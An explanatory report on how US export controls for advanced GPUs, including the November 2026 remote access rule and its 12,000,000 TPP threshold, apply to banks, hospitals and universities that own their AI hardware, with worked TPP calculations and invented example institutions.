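# How US GPU Export Controls Apply to Computing Hardware That Banks, Hospitals and Other Institutions Own

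## What the controls regulate and how owning chips differs from renting them

United States export controls on advanced computing hardware are federal rules about which chips and servers may leave the country, who abroad may have them, and for what purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules as part of the broader Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train and run large artificial intelligence models. In this report, a "controlled chip" is any chip or server in the EAR's advanced computing categories, chiefly entries 3A090 and 4A090.

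Public debate about the controls has mostly concerned chipmakers, Chinese AI companies and the data centers that rent computing power to them. But banks, hospital systems and universities buy the same chips. Many install them in their own buildings and use them mainly for their own work, which is called on-premises compute. An institution that owns and runs its chips this way is an owner-operator.

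The EAR reach such an owner through general terms that BIS wrote for exporters of every kind. Since November 19, 2026 they may also reach it through a rule that BIS wrote with data centers in mind, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This remote access rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it already binds while the agency collects comments. It requires a license for controlled chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. The EAR list those countries as Country Group D:5, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. (Readers who open the rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older documents have "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)

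### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Whether BIS has authority over a chip is a separate question from whether anybody needs its permission. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what is "subject to the EAR", and therefore under BIS's authority. The list includes everything physically in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is now, foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or software. The last category is important for GPUs because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for advanced computing items. A chip shipped directly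 from a Taiwanese factory to Singapore can therefore fall under US rules.

A license is required only where another part of the EAR imposes that requirement, not merely because the authority exists. For hardware, the requirement nearly always applies to one of three events.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as the same thing between two foreign countries. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a "change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country, so the item doesn't have to move. BIS's plain-language *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) describes a transfer more narrowly, as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another, but the regulation's wider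 wording is binding. If a company in Singapore buys servers to detect payment fraud and a year later hands them over, without moving them, to an outside customer's AI project, it has made an in-country transfer because both the user and the use have changed.

According to BIS guidance, a US-origin item remains subject to the EAR no matter how many times its owners reexport, transfer or sell it. A clinic in Kuala Lumpur that buys used servers from a local dealer is taking part in an in-country transfer under US rules, even if neither party has ever dealt with an American company.

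A hospital in Ohio that buys servers from a US distributor for its own machine room needs no export license to buy or run them. The servers are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States. But the purchase is neither an export nor a reexport, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign country is involved. It is also not an in-country transfer, which by definition happens abroad.

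A few things can change this normal case. If the distributor knows that the buyer means to ship the servers on to a forbidden recipient, it can't go ahead with the sale, because one of the EAR's ten general prohibitions forbids proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur. If the hospital later sells its retired servers to a dealer in Dubai, that shipment is an export, and the hospital may well be the exporter.

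Employing foreign staff is usually less of an export-control problem than it seems. Under § 734.13, releasing technology (know-how) or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The definition expressly excludes object code, the compiled form in which most software runs, and does not mention the use of a machine. A Chinese radiologist who logs in to the hospital's cluster to analyze scans therefore does not receive an export of the chip by doing so. Giving her controlled technical data about the chip's design would be a deemed export, but hospitals rarely hold such data.

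### Three tests, each able to require a license

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts an exporter starts from: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The fifth covers conduct such as financing a weapons project, so for a bank it relates more to its lending than to its computing hardware. For AI chips, the other four facts reduce to three tests.

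One test depends on the item and its destination. The buyer or seller classifies the hardware, largely by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, and then checks the country it is going to. The H200, a controlled data-center GPU sold by Nvidia, may need a license for one country but not for another. The remote access rule added a license requirement for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets certain reporting conditions.

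A second test depends on who owns the buyer, wherever the buyer is located. In October 2023 BIS established what the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described as a worldwide licensing requirement for controlled chips going to any company that is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered there. Controlled chips for a Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary therefore need a license, just as they would for its parent in Shanghai.

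The third test is how the goods or computing power will be used. BIS has long required licenses for goods that otherwise don't need them when the sender knows they will support, for example, a missile program. The remote access rule adds another such use, supplying computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Use tests depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer knowledge from warning signs that a party chose to ignore.

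A buyer that passes one test is still subject to the others. BIS states in its 2015 guidance that the end user or end use may create a license requirement even where the destination does not. An institution's location and parent are usually settled at delivery, barring a takeover, but its use of the chips can change at any time afterwards. Because a change of use abroad can be an in-country transfer, each change raises the question of whether a license is needed.

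### Why cloud computing needed a rule of its own

These controls are designed for cases where a chip goes to the person who wants to use it. In cloud computing, however, a provider buys and keeps the chips, and customers elsewhere run their work on them over the internet.

In October 2008 an unnamed requester asked BIS how the EAR applied to companies that offered computing capacity online. BIS (2009) answered in January in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to one requester's facts. It wrote that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty under the EAR to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the resulting data when a customer exported it.

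A provider could still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals. A US provider also needed a license if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, because a separate section restricts what US persons may do whether or not any item moves. Outside such cases, the customer's identity did not matter. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that foreign customers use on a US server without downloading it. The customer sends data in and gets processed data back, and no software is exported.

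In 2009 this was a sensible reading of a regulation about shipments, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had AI in mind. Its effect changed when BIS began to restrict the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not lawfully receive a controlled chip could rent access to one from, for example, a Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia, because the ownership test applied to the buyer, which was Malaysian. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls before the new rule did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

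The remote access rule came four years after the first chip controls. BIS released the original restrictions on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the update that introduced the ownership test. Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted that the update did not regulate cloud infrastructure providers but asked for comments on doing so. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that created the remote access rule.

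In response to the 2023 request, *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommended against controls on US companies that rent computing power to Chinese entities. One reason was that the ownership test already closed the most worrying route, in which Chinese cloud companies build their own data centers outside China. The test did cover those data centers, but it did not cover a data center in a third country whose owner had no Chinese parent. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop remote computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries".

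The route always carried some risk. In May 2025 BIS revised its earlier advice in a *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explained that sending chips to a foreign cloud provider could already require a license if the sender knew that the provider would train AI models for companies from the countries of concern, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. How much past cloud business was lawful remains in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions on this point in the new rule "significant but contestable".

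BIS closed the gap by adding a use of chips that triggers the license requirement, not by declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley Rein reads the new rule as narrowing the old position without wholly overturning it. The requirement still attaches to the chip when someone exports, reexports or transfers it. If a data center abroad starts supplying enough computing power to D:5 companies after its chips have arrived, its use of the chips has changed. BIS's unusual definition of in-country transfer covers that change, so BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a license. The legal basis for the requirement is the ownership and operation of hardware, and a bank with its own GPUs owns and operates hardware too.

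### What changes when the user owns the hardware

A cloud provider runs chips that its customers use. It signs contracts with them, bills them and can cut them off, so regulators can place duties on the provider and expect to reach thousands of users. BIS tried this in January 2024, when it proposed that US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers run customer identification programs, with "know your customer" checks like those banks perform on account holders. An owner-operator is buyer, operator and user at once, so in the simplest case it has no separate customer to identify.

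| | Cloud provider | Owner-operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the chips | The provider | The institution |
| Who runs the machines | The provider | The institution |
| Who chooses the work | Customers, often out of the provider's sight | The institution's own staff |
| Whose headquarters the chip seller can check | The provider's, which may differ from the user's | The institution's, which is also the user's |
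| Who can refuse a user later on | The provider | Only the institution itself |

An owner-operator is easier to regulate in one respect. When BIS checks who bought the chips, it also checks who uses them, so the gap that led to the remote access rule does not arise. The ownership test applies to a Chinese-owned company when it buys its own GPUs, whatever country it orders them in.

Owned chips are harder to regulate than rented ones in one respect, because no outside company sees who logs in once the servers are running. The seller's checks end at delivery. A cloud provider has its own legal exposure and a reason to notice an odd customer, though not always the means. The requester in 2008 told BIS that a provider "has no visibility to the actual application run by the customer", which is still true of much rented computing. In those cases, the provider knows who is paying and how much capacity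 they use, but not what they do with it.

In practice the two columns overlap, because an institution that owns chips may also supply computing power to others. A university lets a partner institute run jobs on its cluster at night. A bank buys GPUs in one country and opens them to subsidiaries in six others. A hospital gives a start-up access to its machines in exchange for a share in the product. These owners may not charge for the computing power, and they don't think of themselves as cloud companies. But the remote access rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a D:5 company, and that wording does not depend on whether the supplier's business is selling cloud services.

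### Why banks and hospitals keep hardware in house

Renting would spare these institutions most of the work of complying with export controls. A bank that rents H200 capacity never takes delivery of a chip, and the provider handles the export paperwork. Institutions that buy anyway do so for reasons unrelated to export controls.

Confidentiality is the obvious reason to own chips rather than rent them. Patient records and account data are among the most sensitive information that private organizations hold. The law seldom forbids sending them to a cloud provider, and US health privacy rules, for instance, allow it under a suitable contract. But each outside company that handles the data is another party to vet and another place where a breach can start.

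Supervision also gives banks, at least, a reason to own their machines. Financial regulators hold a bank responsible for the services it outsources. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to have a plan for leaving those that support critical functions. A bank that owns its machines is still supervised, but it has one fewer large supplier in its register.

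Whether owning a GPU is cheaper than renting one depends almost entirely on how busy it is. As an illustration in round numbers, if a GPU costs $40,000 to buy, house and power over its life, and renting one costs $2.50 an hour, buying breaks even after 16,000 hours of use. That takes less than two years if the chip runs around the clock, but about nine years if it runs a fifth of the time, and by then it is obsolete. Owning may therefore suit a hospital that runs imaging models day and night, but probably not a research group that trains one model each spring.

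Delay is another reason to own chips rather than rent them. A bank has a fraction of a second to check each card payment for fraud, and sending the data to a distant data center uses up part of that time. A radiology department also wants its tools to keep working when the building's internet connection fails.

### Three invented institutions

The three invented buyers below make the rules easier to follow. Their numbers were chosen to show where different thresholds and tests apply.

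The first is a US hospital system that bought 256 H200 GPUs from a US distributor and uses them in Ohio to read scans and draft clinical notes. No export has taken place, so its questions are about which outsiders it allows to use the GPUs and where it sends the machines when it replaces them.

The second is a bank headquartered in Singapore, with 1,024 H200s at two connected sites there and a branch in Shanghai. It has no Chinese parent, but Singapore is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so the destination test applies to any further purchase. The use test is relevant because staff in Shanghai would like to use the bank's models, which run on the chips in Singapore. The bank has to work out whether that makes it a supplier of computing power to a company of the kind the remote access rule describes. The link between the two sites also matters, because BIS adds together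 the computing power of networked facilities that work as one.

The third is the London branch of a bank headquartered in Beijing, which wants 64 H200s for risk modeling. The ownership test applies because the bank is headquartered in a D:5 country, even though this is by far the smallest of the three orders and the United Kingdom is a close US ally. Under BIS's published view of cloud services, the branch could have rented the use of 64 such chips from a British provider before November 2026. Whether it still can depends on how much computing power it rents.

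## Measuring the hardware against the chip thresholds

A chip's TPP largely determines whether export controls cover it. An institution's aggregate TPP, the sum across all its chips, determines how close it is to the 12,000,000 threshold in the remote access rule. An owner can calculate both from the manufacturer's datasheet in a few minutes, but can easily get them wrong by a factor of two or eight.

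### Which chips and servers count

BIS gives each kind of controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN), and advanced processors fall under ECCN 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restated that entry in January, and a BIS correction reprinted the same criteria a month later. The criteria combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters.

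| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A large data-center GPU has a TPP several times the 4,800 threshold, so it is covered regardless of its density. Density affects the classification of smaller chips, which a buyer could use in large numbers. A hospital might own an Nvidia L4, a 72-watt card for running trained models, without considering it advanced hardware. The L4's TPP is only about 1,940, but its chip measures about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.6. That density puts it in 3A090.a, the same category as chips eight times as fast.

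A chip falls outside both categories if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 5000 Ada, a workstation card with a TPP of about 4,180, is outside both for this reason, although its density would otherwise put it in 3A090.a. The entry still covers workstation cards with a TPP of 4,800 or above, so their buyers have to check the license exceptions that BIS offers for such cards. Much of the rest of 3A090 concerns chip factories and packaging companies and is not relevant to a hospital or bank. The entry's last paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, which the remote access rule excludes.

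Institutions rarely buy bare chips, so their paperwork usually shows the classification of a server. The relevant entry is ECCN 4A090, whose original wording, reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing 3A090 chips. Some products belong to a different entry because of another feature, such as encryption. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine of those entries to cover products that contain a controlled chip. Seven of the entries are for hardware (3A001.z, 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z, 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z) and two are for software (5D002.z and 5D992.z).

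A computer's status depends on the chip inside it. If a chip falls outside 3A090 because it is a modest workstation part, BIS treats the computer containing it as outside 4A090 and the .z paragraphs too. Institutions can check by asking the seller for each product's ECCN. An ECCN of 3A090, 4A090 or anything ending in .z means the item is controlled, and Morrison Foerster lists all three groups as covered by the remote access rule.

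### Calculating TPP from a datasheet

BIS defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each of these multiply-and-add steps as two operations. A datasheet figure in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) already includes it, so the buyer's version of the formula is shorter:

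TPP = dense teraflops × bit length

BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 4,800 at either bit length. When the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

Recent GPUs have a sparse mode that skips half the multiplications when the data contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Manufacturers often publish the speed of this mode because it is twice as high, but BIS uses the dense speed, which is measured without skipping any multiplications.

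Nvidia (2023), in its H200 datasheet, gives 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits, with a footnote reading "With sparsity". Half of that is 1,979, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The full set of formats shows why the choice of bit length matters:

| H200 number format | Datasheet teraflops | Dense teraflops | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 1,979 (sparse) | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
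| FP64, on the tensor cores | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP32 | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |

A university physics department that runs its simulations in 64-bit arithmetic might pick the FP64 row and conclude that an H200 falls below 4,800, when it is actually far above that threshold.

These figures are for the SXM version of the H200, which sits on a special board in servers with four or eight GPUs. The H200 NVL, a card version, is slower. Nvidia lists it at 3,341 sparse teraflops at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 13,364. A purchase record that lists only "H200" isn't enough to calculate the TPP.

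The B200, a data-center GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, shows how mislabeling a speed as sparse can distort the TPP. The-dsvolk's web table *nvidia dc chips comparison* lists the chip's 8-bit speed as 4,500 teraflops and labels that figure sparse. If the label were right, the dense speed would be half that and the TPP would be 18,000, barely more than the H200's. But TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the 12,000,000 threshold at around 330 B200s, which only works if 4,500 is the dense speed and the TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000.

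The H100 column in the same table confirms that its labels are unreliable. It lists 989 teraflops at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, both as sparse. According to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, the 8-bit label is correct, but 989 is the dense speed at 16 bits. The manufacturer's own datasheet, including its footnotes, is the only safe starting point.

An imaging laboratory might have a workstation with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card. Nvidia advertises about 4,000 trillion operations per second for the card, at 4 bits and with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by the 4-bit length, gives a TPP of about 8,000. This is well above the 4,800 threshold, so the card remains in 3A090.a even though it is a workstation product.

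The total for a whole installation can be wrong for other reasons. The hospital system's 256 H200s probably arrived as 32 servers with eight GPUs each, so an inventory that lists 32 units would understate the total by a factor of eight. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell GPUs, so counting superchips halves the total. Software partitions can inflate the count, because an H200 can appear to users as up to seven separate GPUs even though it is one chip with one TPP. Some people also double the TPP by applying the 2 in BIS's formula to a datasheet figure that already includes it.

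As of August 2026, BIS required applicants for licenses on these chips and servers to state the total aggregated TPP of each item, so the calculation is worth keeping on file.

### What 12,000,000 means in chips and racks

The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power that a data center supplies to or for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The table shows how many chips of each kind it takes to exceed that threshold. The rack figures assume four eight-GPU servers per rack, which is dense for a hospital or bank machine room, since the GPUs in one eight-H200 server can draw 5.6 kilowatts by themselves.

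| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-GPU servers | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 | 76 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | about 8,000 | about 1,500 | 188 | 47 |
| H200 NVL | 13,364 | 898 | 113 | 29 |
| H100 or H200, SXM version | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 24 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 11 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 223 | 28 | 7 |

TechPowerUp's rounded figures of 750 H100s and 330 B200s agree with this. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72, and five of those racks are enough.

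The exact crossing point depends on the speed figure used for each chip, and the margin is too small to plan an installation around. The 758th H200 takes the total to 12,000,656, just over the threshold. Using Lockwood's 16-bit speed of 989.4 teraflops, 758 chips total 11,999,443 and fall just short.

The three invented institutions, assuming they all bought the SXM version, come out as follows:

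| Institution | H200s | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital system | 256 | 4,052,992 | 34% |
| Singapore bank, both sites | 1,024 | 16,211,968 | 135% |
| London branch of the Beijing bank | 64 | 1,013,248 | 8% |

The hospital could not exceed the threshold even if it handed over every GPU it has, but the Singapore bank could. If the bank split its chips evenly between two sites, each would have 8,105,984 TPP and neither would exceed the threshold alone. Whether the bank exceeded it would then depend largely on whether the sites are linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The London branch still needs a license to buy its chips, however small its total TPP.

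These totals cover everything installed, which may be more than the rule counts. Morrison Foerster writes of *access* exceeding 12,000,000, which suggests counting only what D:5 companies can use. TechPowerUp describes aggregate TPP as the sum for every accelerator in the facility. The Singapore bank could be above the threshold on one reading and below it on the other. The installed total is still the right number to calculate first, because an institution whose total is below the threshold is below it on either reading. An owner close to the threshold should list any uncontrolled workstation cards separately, because neither account makes clear whether they count.

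### How large real institutional clusters are

Several institutions have announced enough about their own machines to allow an estimate.

| Owner | Announced GPUs | Estimated aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, a drug-discovery company | 504 H100s | 8.0 million | 66% |
| University of Florida | 504 B200s | 18.1 million | 151% |
| Eli Lilly, a drug company | More than 1,000 B300s | At least 54 million | At least 450% |

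Recursion and the University of Florida have the same number of GPUs in the same number of servers, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold because one bought a generation later. The university's earlier AI cluster had 1,120 A100s, with a total TPP of 5.6 million. Its newer cluster has more than three times the TPP with fewer than half as many GPUs.

Hardware at banks and hospitals is harder to measure because they tend to announce the product line but not the number of chips. BNY, the New York bank, announced in March 2024 that it was deploying a cluster with "dozens" of Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers. Three dozen would total about 4.6 million, and BNY would need eight dozen to exceed the threshold. Mayo Clinic announced in July 2025 that it had deployed Nvidia's B200 servers, which also hold eight GPUs each. It would need 42 of them to exceed the threshold.

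The typical hospital or bank probably has much less hardware than these few examples suggest, because institutions with big machines are the most likely to issue press releases. Still, some organizations that aren't cloud providers can evidently reach the threshold. Size alone doesn't trigger the controls. Lilly could run ten times as many GPUs for its own research without supplying computing power to a D:5 company.

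### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures peak arithmetic performance, but much of a cluster's usefulness for AI depends on other things, such as memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processor and the same TPP, but Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes of memory running at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. When a large language model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H200 can therefore be considerably faster at a task hospitals and banks care about, even though it adds no more to the owner's total TPP than an H100 does.

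In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of some chip exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. Applicants must also report the chip's memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. The 12,000,000 threshold has no similar requirements for memory or connections between chips.

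Connections matter because GPUs training a large model together must constantly exchange results. An H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring GPUs through Nvidia's NVLink, compared with 128 through an ordinary server slot. A hospital with 100 separate machines for reading scans has the same totals as a laboratory with the same chips wired together for training, but only the laboratory could train a large model efficiently.

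Real machines also run below their peak. Lockwood calculates that supercomputers built from H100s and H200s reach 55 to 59 teraflops per GPU on the standard ranking benchmark, compared with a theoretical 67. That benchmark is almost pure arithmetic, and everyday work runs even further below the peak. A more serious gap for institutional owners is that TPP is a rate and does not measure how long the hardware is used. Opening all 1,024 of the Singapore bank's GPUs to an outside company for one weekend would exceed 12,000,000 TPP but provide only about 49,000 GPU-hours, while opening 700 of them all year would stay below 12,000,000 TPP and provide about 6.1 million GPU-hours.

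Replacing old hardware can also take an institution past the threshold, even if it adds no GPUs. If the hospital system swaps its 256 H200s for 256 B200s, its total rises from 4.1 million to 9.2 million. If it chooses B300s instead, the total reaches about 13.8 million and passes the threshold. Part of the difference between the B200 and B300 totals comes from the rule that the highest TPP counts. The B300 is much faster than the B200 at 4 bits but about equal at 8, so a hospital whose imaging models run at 8 or 16 bits would gain little extra speed by choosing the B300 over the B200.

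BIS could address this by raising the threshold as chips improve, or by adding a second measure as it did in January. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up TPP. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

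## Deciding whether the purchase needs a license

An institution that knows its hardware's classification can work out whether a purchase needs a license by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the hardware leaving the United States, moving between two foreign countries, or going to a new user or use within a foreign country? If none of these is true, the purchase needs no export license and the other questions don't matter.
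2. In which country will the hardware end up? Stops along the way don't count.
3. Where does the buyer have its headquarters?
4. Where does the buyer's ultimate parent have its headquarters?

The table shows the outcomes for chips in category 3A090.a, such as the H200, and for servers that contain them. If a buyer fits more than one column, the rightmost of those columns applies.

| Where the hardware is going | Buyer with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent | Buyer with no US or D:5 headquarters or ultimate parent | Buyer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
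|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the United States | No license | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No license if the sender meets the reporting conditions | License | License |
| A country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Macau | License | License | License |
| Any other country, such as the UK or Japan | No license | No license | License |

"License" here means that the sale needs a license unless a license exception covers it. "No license" means that the purchase test doesn't require one, but the planned use of the chips could still require one.

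A lease abroad can require a license, as a sale can. If a hospital in Bangkok leases a server from a Thai finance company, the hospital is a new end user within Thailand, so the lease needs a license just as ordering the server from California would.

### The restored groups and the five added countries

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 is BIS's list for national security controls and includes Kazakhstan. D:4 concerns missile technology and includes Egypt and Kuwait. D:5 is the arms-embargo list. BIS sometimes adds or removes countries, so a buyer should check the current lists, in Supplement No. 1 to Part 740 of the EAR, before each order.

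These requirements needed restoring because the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced them, for the faster chips, with a single worldwide requirement. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still contained the worldwide wording in June 2026, although BIS had stopped enforcing most of it a year earlier. If BIS had deleted that wording without replacing it, there would have been no license requirement based on destination for an H200 going to Egypt or Kuwait.

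Some countries are on both a restricted list and one of BIS's lists of closer partners, groups A:5 and A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 and A:6. The June text excluded these countries from the license requirement for slower 3A090.b chips. A hospital in Tel Aviv should check whether the restored requirement for faster chips also excludes them before assuming it needs a license.

The five added countries are in a different position because BIS named them individually. In the rule's summary, BIS describes their risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal", and a few pages later it makes the stronger claim that the risk is "unacceptable". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not set out the evidence for either description country by country. It also notes that the rule came during a controversy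 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of export-control violations, though BIS does not cite that case as a reason.

The objection matters for planning because, without published criteria, a bank in Manila or Mexico City has no good way to judge whether its country might be designated next. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it lists import restrictions and new chip license requirements among the possible consequences. An institution that takes delivery in stages should therefore check the destination again before each shipment.

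The license requirement for the five countries probably doesn't cover the slower 3A090.b chips. BIS put the requirement in the paragraph of § 742.6 that, as of June, covered only 3A090.a chips and related products. The 3A090.b chips had a separate paragraph, limited to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. If BIS kept that division, a hospital in Jakarta with no Chinese parent can buy a server with 3A090.b chips without a license. The seller should confirm this against the amended text, because it is inferred from where BIS placed the requirement and BIS hasn't said it directly.

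### The exclusion for US companies

Because of the exclusion for US companies, a bank run from New York can equip its Singapore office without a license, and so can the bank's Singapore subsidiary.

The exclusion covers only the five added countries. The same New York bank needs a license to send an identical server to its office in Kuwait, which is in D:4. A German or Japanese bank gets no exclusion in Singapore, even though it could install the same server in Frankfurt or Tokyo without a license.

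A US headquarters doesn't exempt a Chinese-owned company from the license requirement. Suppose a Boston medical imaging company owned by a group in Shenzhen wants a server for its laboratory in Malaysia. The company meets the wording of the exclusion because its own headquarters is in the United States. But the separate requirement for buyers whose ultimate parent is in a D:5 country still applies, so the server needs a license.

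The exclusion requires a report from the exporter, reexporter or transferor, according to Morrison Foerster. In an ordinary sale, that is the equipment supplier, but an owner-operator has the duty when it sends the hardware itself. If the New York bank moves 16 servers from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur, it is the reexporter and must report the move.

The reports are due monthly under a new section of the EAR, § 743.10, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article by Gayed (2026). Gayed gives December 1, 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle in one place and as the first deadline in another, so anyone who shipped in November should check the section itself. Because the exclusion depends on these reports, a buyer relying on it would be wise to have the supplier promise in the contract to file them, and to ask for confirmation afterwards.

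Hosting arrangements are less clear. The New York bank might put its servers in a Singapore company's data center, where that company signs for the delivery. Morrison Foerster's summary describes the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users", meaning the party that receives the goods abroad or the party that uses them. Under that wording, the exclusion should apply because the bank is the end user. The shipping documents still need to name the bank as the end user, because otherwise the shipment looks like a sale to a Singapore company.

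### Whether a small order needs a license

No minimum quantity appears to apply. The June text of § 742.6 requires a license for "items" in each category and sets no minimum number, value or TPP. BIS also mentions no minimum when it describes the new requirement for the five countries. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is part of a separate test for whether a data center supplies computing power to D:5 companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small quantities, but Gayed reports that the November rule removed it.

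A hospital in São Paulo therefore needs a license to buy one eight-GPU H200 server, whose TPP is about 1 percent of that threshold. It needs a license even for a single Nvidia L4 card, unless an exception applies. A US bank can install thousands of H200s in Singapore without a license as long as the sender reports them.

Having no minimum order size is sensible, because a smuggler could otherwise split a large order among many small buyers and make each purchase look harmless. But the hospital then has to go through licensing for one machine, with less money and fewer lawyers than almost any other buyer. The US exclusion makes the contrast worse, because it depends on the buyer's nationality and not on the size of the order. The question of whether BIS could exempt small buyers without making smuggling easier comes up again when an institution tries to obtain the hardware.

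### Chinese-owned buyers in any country

The right-hand column of the table applies in the same way wherever the buyer is located outside the United States. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) confirms that this is true whether the buyer itself or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

The license requirement covers some buyers who might not think of themselves as Chinese, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. A Hong Kong bank whose ultimate parent is in London is still headquartered in a D:5 destination, so it needs a license to buy H200s for its Sydney branch. The London parent could buy the same hardware for its own use in Sydney without one.

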